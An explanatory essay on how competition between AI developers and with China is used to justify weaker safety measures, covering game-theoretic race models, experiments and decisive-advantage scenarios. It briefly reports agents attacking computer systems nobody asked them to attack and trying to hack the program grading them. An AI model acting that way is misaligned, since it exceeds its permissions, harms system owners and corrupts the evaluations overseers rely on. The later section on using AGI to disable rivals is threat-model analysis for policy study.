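# Racing to build AGI: how competition between AI developers and with China is used to justify weaker safety measures

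## The argument and the two races it refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of that work. Neither term has a precise boundary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves "AGI" for systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive field, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems that can automate most human tasks.

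A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. As of December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX also compete in the United States, and the main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax.

Executives at American developers and officials in Washington often argue that safety measures must not slow development, because a less careful company or a rival country, usually China, would then build AGI first. These measures are mostly testing, safeguards and alignment. Testing means looking for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in a model, ideally before release. A tester might check, for example, whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards stop people from misusing an ability the model has, as when a filter blocks requests about pathogens. Alignment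 means getting a model to act as its designers and users intend, which developers are far from achieving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

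1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever is first gains a lasting lead, perhaps a decisive one.
3. The likeliest other winner is worse than us.
4. Safety measures cost time.
5. Our lead is too small to spend that time.

Therefore we should move faster, test less or regulate lightly.

"We" may be a company, a government or an army. People who make this argument rarely state all five steps, but the conclusion depends on every one. If nobody else is close to building AGI, or if coming second is only a small disadvantage, there is no hurry. If the other likely winner would be no worse, losing is not a disaster. If testing takes a few weeks and the leader is years ahead, it has time to test. The later sections examine these premises in turn.

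Someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway, that the winner will gain a great deal and that the rival is bad has a reason to enter the race. To justify weakening safety measures, they must also believe that those measures will slow them down and that their lead is small. People who defend weaker safety measures often argue at length for entering the race and then treat the last two claims as settled.

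The belief in a lasting lead usually rests on recursive self-improvement, which means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. As Amadori and colleagues lay out the reasoning, the speed of AI research now depends on human researchers, but once AI systems do most of that research, it will depend on how good those systems are. The developer with the best systems will then improve fastest and its lead will grow, so even a lead of a few months could become impossible to overcome. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process had already begun across the industry and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. It is a separate question whether such a lead would amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for complete world domination.

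Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the national version of the argument from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controls it can dominate competitors that do not; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power; and some other actor is racing or probably will. They define a state as racing when its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before others. Such a state therefore gives priority to avoiding rules that would slow its own developers and to trying to slow developers elsewhere.

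An American official who uses the argument about China can appeal to national self-interest, and has to show only that a Chinese victory would be worse for the United States, not that it would be worse for the world. A company has more to show, because few regulators would relax a rule to protect its shareholders from a competitor's success. A developer that uses the argument in public therefore has to claim that its rival's success would be worse for everybody.

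Some reasons for speed have nothing to do with rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two that supporters of racing often give: the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, would arrive sooner, and alignment researchers may learn more from more capable models, so a delay would hold up their work too. In practice, speakers mix these reasons with the fear of losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and explains in the same sentence that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. A reliable agreement with every rival would remove the fear of losing, but the other reasons for speed would remain.

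### The race between developers and the race with China

Frontier developers compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash." The other race is said to be between the United States and China, each trying to be the first to reach AGI or, more broadly, AI leadership. This claim is popular in Washington, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

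The two races need different remedies. Congress could slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a single statute, leaving their relative positions roughly unchanged. It has no such power over DeepSeek or Alibaba, so to slow them the United States would need an agreement with Beijing or a way to deny them chips. Doubts about whether the United States can restrain Chinese developers therefore don't automatically apply to its own.

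Public debate conflates the two races. In his September essay, Amodei warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI more acute, and called on the industry to slow down. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed. The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump responded by talking about the race with China instead. He said the United States is leading China, and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

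House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument two days later. He said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and the essay states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Johnson's remark about China also doesn't support his claim about self-regulation. Even if China were only a week behind, companies competing for market share might still regulate themselves badly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent separated the two issues more clearly, saying both that AI developers should answer for what they create and that America must stay ahead.

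Companies make the same substitution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. OpenAI thus presents a dispute with the people whose work it trains on as a matter of national security. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, warn that an arms race can put real pressure on developers or simply give "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety."

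It is hard to tell from outside which of these is happening, but it helps to ask who gains from the haste. If a developer cuts its testing short to release a model a week before an American competitor, that week changes which American company leads. It helps the United States against China only if the haste also moves the whole American industry forward, and anyone who defends the decision by pointing to China needs to give a reason to think it does.

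Executives also differ in which race they mean. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are concerned mainly with an economic contest, and Amodei with authoritarian control of AI, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). This contrast is probably too simple, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both Altman and Amodei for the view that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

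### When the rival was Google

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says that geopolitical competition has taken over AI policy debates since 2022. The reasoning is older, and in an important early case the fear was that an American company would win.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." In the same email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator. A month later Altman described the mission as "to create the first general AI" and to use it for individual empowerment. OpenAI launched that December.

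The short message of May 2015 already combines a technology that can't be stopped, a reward for building it first and a rival who shouldn't win. It does not mention China. In February 2016 Musk explained his objection to Google, which owned DeepMind. He wrote that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy."

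That same month Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." DeepMind did not build AGI in those years. Overestimating a rival is risky in an argument about safety, though it may be sound business advice, because a developer who does so also underestimates how much time it has for testing.

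Anthropic's founders later reasoned similarly. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* recounts that a group of researchers left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives and started Anthropic in 2021, stating that they wanted to put safety first. The company still makes this argument. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety." Altman and Musk had made the argument about Google, but Anthropic applies it to any less careful company, and Amodei's 2026 essays also apply it to authoritarian states.

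Neither set of founders argued for weaker safety. Altman's first email promised that the new organisation would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, and the follow-up in June made safety "a first-class requirement." Their reasoning supports entering the race, but with more care than other developers. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He says the strategy is to set an example that competitors must copy. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and Amodei reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

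But Amodei also concedes that the example works best when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google would not be first, and former OpenAI staff then founded another competitor. The difficulty with this kind of reasoning is that each new company, however sincere its founders, gave the existing ones further evidence that someone would build AGI whatever they did. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* goes further, arguing that Anthropic's own focus has shifted from cautious research towards commercial products for Amazon and the military.

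### Hegseth's version

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given the clearest official statement of the full argument, including the part about safety. In a 9 January AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth told senior commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins." He said they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ..."

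The memo does not define "alignment", and in a Pentagon document the word could refer to agreement between offices. Arbel and Tokson read it as alignment between humans and AI, the usual reading. Whichever meaning is intended, the surrounding orders call for fewer checks. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks".

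The memo is about the military's adoption of AI, not the building of AGI, and Hegseth writes of "adversaries" without naming China. It also links the two races in the opposite direction, with the military race drawing on the commercial one. Hegseth describes the military race as "fueled by" commercial innovation and wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Companies competing for customers would thus set the pace at which soldiers receive new systems, and if a developer skipped testing to beat a competitor, the military would be using the less-tested model within a month.

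Hegseth offers no estimate of either risk. The memo also asserts that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI, much as Trump said in September that America leads China. A country that is ahead can still lack time for safety measures, but only if its lead is short compared with the delay they would cause. Neither Hegseth nor Trump gave a figure for the lead or the delay.

The administration has since asked for more than speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a later presidential memo requires national security AI to be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, controllable and "steerable to the commander's intent", and requires contractors to prove this as a term of their contracts. They can hardly do so without the test and evaluation that Hegseth had listed as a blocker.

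## Why racing rewards spending less on safety

A developer that wants safe AI can still cut corners when a rival is close, doing less testing, safeguarding or checking than it would choose with no rival nearby. Since at least 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when cutting corners benefits a developer. Their models are crude, but they show which beliefs make a developer more likely to do it.

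### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first AI. Later studies of AI races still cite the model. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because nobody runs their AIs.

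A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e to the losers, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams could reach one gradually, each reducing its safety a little at a time as the others do the same.

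In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and a success is worth e more when it is the team's own. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
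- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. That costs it ε/n.

Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives a number above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If µ is 1, a team that abandons every precaution can make up the gap between the least and the most capable team. Two teams with maximum enmity then settle on s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and there is no disaster. They also take full precautions if enmity stays at its maximum but µ rises to 2, because skipping safety then gives less of an advantage relative to capability.

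The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know, and surprisingly, more information can increase it. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ at 2, the chance is zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 33 percent if each team learns only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both capabilities are public. This happens because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, while a team that doesn't know its capability chooses its precautions for an average situation.

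When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it took more precautions, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own, and would consider the risk worth taking. Anthropic has made a similar claim about countries. According to The Decoder, the company warned in a May 2026 paper that a neck-and-neck race with China would erode safety standards, and it argued for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the model, though, a lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to take more precautions rather than to get even further ahead.

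In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so it can use what it learns about a rival to decide how much risk to take but can't respond to what the rival does next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing by both firms no longer is. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

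In this version, secrecy does harm because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. Real developers constantly revise their plans and often keep their newest models private, so this version seems the better guide to whether they should reveal their progress.

The 2013 model also assumes that precautions slow a team down, since it subtracts s directly from the team's score. It therefore can't be evidence for that claim, which is the fourth premise of the racing argument.

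### Two developers, four outcomes

An example with two developers and invented numbers illustrates the effect of enmity. Winning without a disaster is worth 100, and a disaster is worth 0. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and a winner that cuts corners causes one 20 percent of the time. If both developers behave alike, each wins half the time, but a developer that cuts corners beats a careful rival 80 percent of the time.

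Finally, suppose that losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe is worth 20. If both developers are careful, each has a 47.5 percent chance of winning safely (half of 95 percent) and the same chance of losing to a safe rival. Each developer's expected payoff is then 0.475 × 100 + 0.475 × 20 = 57. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

| | Losing safely is worth 20 | Losing safely is worth 80 |
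|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 57 each | 85.5 each |
| One cuts corners | 67.8 for the corner-cutter, 31.8 for the careful developer | 79.2 for the corner-cutter, 70.2 for the careful developer |
| Both cut corners | 48 each | 72 each |

When losing is worth 20, a developer facing a careful rival gets a payoff of 67.8 by cutting corners and 57 by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the developer gets 48 by doing the same and 31.8 by being careful. Each developer therefore does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. Both do so and get 48 each, though they would have gotten 57 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

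When losing safely is worth 80, a developer with a careful rival gets 85.5 by being careful and 79.2 by cutting corners. A developer whose rival cuts corners gets 72 by doing the same and 70.2 by being careful. Mutual care is therefore now stable, but mutual corner-cutting is too. Each developer would like to be careful but needs assurance that the other will be. With these odds, mutual care becomes stable once losing safely is worth about 58, and mutual corner-cutting stops being stable only above 87.5.

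The two columns differ only in the developers' opinion of each other. The technology, the winner's prize, the odds and the chance of an accident at each level of care are the same. Persuading a company or a government that a rival's victory would be intolerable therefore gives it more reason to cut corners on safety. In the example, going from mutual care to mutual corner-cutting raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 20 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same danger among officials, who might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

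It also takes only one hostile developer to make both cut corners. Suppose the first developer values losing safely at 20 and the second values it at 80. The first cuts corners whatever the second does. The second knows this, and expects 72 from cutting corners and 70.2 from being careful. It therefore cuts corners too, although it doesn't much mind losing and would have been careful if its rival had been.

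The fear may still be justified, since a rival's victory might really be worth only 20. But a speaker who exaggerates how bad the rival is makes a disaster more likely, and faces no penalty if the exaggeration turns out to be wrong. In 2016, for instance, Musk feared a victory by DeepMind, which now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic under the same American laws.

### A country's decision to accelerate

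Supporters of a national race to AGI generally have the left-hand column in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by racing whatever the other does. They dispute it, arguing that supporters overestimate the prize and that one state's racing makes the other more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do so. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and that states that put survival first should want to avoid both.

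A few quantities determine which of these is right. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American public policy research organisation, tries to isolate them. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

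If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from the better odds and loses c by accelerating. If the gain is larger than c, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to hold back or for both to accelerate, and both prefer holding back.

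In the example above, where winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and the slower side has a 20 percent chance of winning, a government gains by accelerating against a restrained rival as long as c is below 24. If losing is worth 80, it gains only when c is below 6. A government can therefore escape the dilemma if it comes to believe that the shared danger is larger or that second place is less bad.

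In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. This follows from an assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a rival that has already started adds no danger. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong. If a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely, a country has some reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't, which weakens the usual claim that restraint is pointless once China races.

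Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, countries collect ordinary returns from their AI industries. If both countries expect AGI to be far off, these returns matter more than the prize for building it first. The two can then sustain restraint, provided that a careful industry earns more in the meantime than a hurried one and that each country can detect cheating and punish it by accelerating. If both expect AGI within a round or two, the prize for coming first matters more. The belief that AGI is imminent therefore makes cooperation harder, even without any claims about China.

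### More companies, more speed

A two-player model is a reasonable simplification for the United States and China but a poor one for the AI industry, which has more than two competing firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the effect of adding more firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

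They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, even the firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This might help explain why executives warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions of dollars to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone frees each company from having to keep up.

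Giving every firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, the extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms put some of them into safety, while above it they make the outcome more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry of two or three companies.

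Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. He focuses on the period between when AI can automate machine learning engineering and when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them, at the level best for their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

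The 18 months and the 75 percent risk at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets how strongly the companies respond to the prospect of winning so that they race at that speed. He therefore assumes the race and calculates what a rule would change. By his estimate, competition for first place accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, and the rest comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the share from competition for first place falls to 44 percent.

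In the baseline scenario of Gan's paper, three companies each devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research. If a regulator forced them to devote 25 percent but let them keep racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Slowing down helps mostly by allowing more months to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive, and more safety research does not replace those months. The corner-cutting that Armstrong and colleagues describe is therefore only part of the problem, since a developer could devote five times as much computing power to safety and still be going much too fast.

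### What people do in a simulated race

All these results assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested real people, who were recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A round typically paid one or two units of experimental money, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

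The risk fell on players who won or tied, who could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk they faced was 60 or 90 percent. Those in a 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 percent of the time. People who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

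The researchers then looked for other patterns and found most clearly that players copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high (a difference of 0.863 in log-odds), which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 70 percent. When the analysis allows the last moves and the players' positions to interact, the multiple is between 1.8 and 1.9. In the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own baseline, the multiple is about 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

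The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a quarter. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

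Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. An unsafe winner also did no harm to the loser, whereas an AI disaster would. The experiment's best-supported lesson is about imitation, and agrees with the right-hand column of the table, where a developer does well to match whatever the other one does. The researchers calculate that in the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, if players could only be always safe or always unsafe, neither two safe players nor two unsafe ones would have a reason to change. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play a version of the same race, finds their strategies more extreme than people's.

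### The "race to the top"

The models all assume that taking more care makes a developer less likely to win, which Anthropic disputes. If customers prefer safer products and good researchers prefer careful employers, a developer may recover part of what it spends on safety. Amodei calls the resulting competition a "Race to the Top". This idea underlies Anthropic's strategy of setting an example, which includes publishing safety techniques for others to adopt.

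The worked example shows how large this effect would have to be. With the value of losing still at 20, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a corner-cutter has an 80 percent chance of beating a careful rival. That chance falls if a reputation for safety wins the careful developer some customers and engineers. Once it drops to about 62 percent, neither developer gains by cutting corners while the other is careful. Below about 59 percent, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. The race to the top can therefore work even if careful developers remain at some disadvantage, but a reputation for safety has to remove well over half of the corner-cutter's advantage.

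The evidence that it does is thin. Amodei's main example is the effect on other companies when recruits tell them why they chose Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic, but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name a safety practice even if it didn't decide their choice. Other companies may therefore get a false impression of what recruits care about.

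There is some evidence that customers reward a developer for refusing to give up its limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon in a dispute over its limits on military use. But that refusal was in the news, and few customers can tell whether a developer tested its latest model for six weeks or two. Customers may therefore reward public stands on principle while giving companies little reason to do the tedious checking they are most tempted to skip when hurried.

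Rival developers have also adopted safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. A race to the top would produce this result, but *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) notes that companies under the same regulatory pressure might have converged anyway.

The more serious objection accepts that the effect is real. Amodei himself admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to "the top", and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers Anthropic's own safety standard far too low, especially since a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but says the example would have less influence.

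Gan's numbers give some support to this objection. If a fivefold increase in safety spending at racing speed removes less than a third of the risk, while slowing down removes nearly all of it, then an example that makes every company somewhat more careful and somewhat faster could easily leave the world worse off. How the two effects compare in practice is an open question. Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy doesn't settle it, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

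Setting an example of restraint might work better. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. Gan is less hopeful. In his model, rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule.

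Both results require the company to keep its commitment while others pull ahead. *The race to catch Claude* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety framework in February 2026, acknowledging that one company's pledges would not survive among rivals with no such constraints. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic is only the most striking case because it talked most about safety. He also blames the companies for those incentives, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

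## The assumption that the first AGI could disable its competitors

The racing argument depends on the assumption that whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting lead. In the strongest version of this assumption, the winner could stop everyone else from building anything comparable.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead this large. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply than Bostrom's standard of complete world domination. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can single-handedly halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. By this definition, the winner doesn't have to conquer anyone. But a weapon too horrible for its owner to use doesn't count, so a weapon that is decisive for a terrorist group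 may not be decisive for a democracy.

If such an advantage is possible, gaining even a few months can seem worth a large risk. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and a disaster at 0, and has a 60 percent chance of winning if it skips a round of tests and a 50 percent chance if it runs them. Assume that the tests would remove all danger from its own AI and that the rival's AI would be safe. If losing is also worth 0, because the winner will rule the loser, the government does better by skipping the tests unless its untested AI has more than a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If losing is worth 80, that threshold falls to about 3 percent.

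People who hold this belief seem to tolerate more drastic measures. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

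There are four main proposals for how the first AGI could give its owner such power.

### Recursive self-improvement

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider fully automated AI research the most plausible path to dominance. They call it an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people.

Using AI to automate AI research could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose a developer automates its research six months before its rival does, and its progress becomes four times as fast. By the time the rival catches up to that point, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival then speeds up as well and remains six months behind, but the gap in capability is much larger than before. The leader therefore has about six months to use its advantage, unless its progress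 keeps accelerating.

For recursive self-improvement to give the first AGI's developer a large enough lead to disable its competitors, AI has to do nearly all of the research, since otherwise the remaining human work sets the pace. Chip shortages and slow experiments must not cancel out the speedup. The developer also has to keep its results secret. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a trained model is a file, and they think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. A theft during this process would immediately erase much of the lead.

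Estimates of how long an AI would take to reach superintelligence have grown as AI has changed. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" would take minutes, hours or days. Pimpale explains that some theorists who developed these ideas expected AI to consist of explicitly programmed logic and search, which needs no lengthy training and so could improve very quickly. Extrapolating from large language models gives months to years. At that pace, several projects could take off at the same time, with none far ahead.

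Company statements give conflicting evidence about whether an early lead would last. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's earlier prediction that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." But the acceleration Amodei reported in September 2026 was industry-wide. If all the leading developers speed up by the same amount at about the same time, AGI will arrive sooner, but none of them will necessarily gain a larger lead. Amodei was also arguing for a slowdown when he reported this, and he can observe Anthropic's research much better than its competitors'. His statement is decent evidence that AI has begun to accelerate research, but weak evidence that the first company to benefit will leave the others behind.

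### Cyberattacks

A developer with a large lead in AI might break into its rivals' computers, corrupt their models or shut down their data centres. Cyberattacks need no new factories, so they could be the fastest way to turn better AI into power over others. Pimpale notes that cyberweapons require only a computer, not the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for nuclear weapons.

But permanently disabling a rival is much harder than breaking into its systems. The attacker would have to reach every important AI project, including any it didn't know about, and then keep them all from recovering. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a country can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. Many cyberweapons are also most useful while secret, because a victim that learns how an attack works can block the next one. Defenders will have AI too, though perhaps less capable AI than the attacker's.

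A cyberattack could also start a war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The leader in the AGI race would therefore also need to disable the rival's nuclear forces, or be confident that the rival would tolerate the attack.

Wildeford and Delaney make these points about a trailing country trying to sabotage the leader, but most of them apply equally to the leader trying to sabotage a trailing country. Anyone who expects the first AGI to cripple its competitors through hacking should also take seriously the possibility that they could cripple it earlier, when its advantage is smaller.

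### Military technology that defeats nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still inflict unbearable damage on the attacker. Pimpale lists the ways this could fail: the victim's leaders might be dead or unwilling to retaliate, its missiles and submarines might be out of action, or the retaliation might not hurt enough because the attacker has missile defences or shelters. An advantage that causes none of these failures isn't decisive, since the rival can still deter its use.

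Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could overcome deterrence. They mention advanced missile defences, drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but put more weight on how quickly such a country could develop and field one breakthrough after another.

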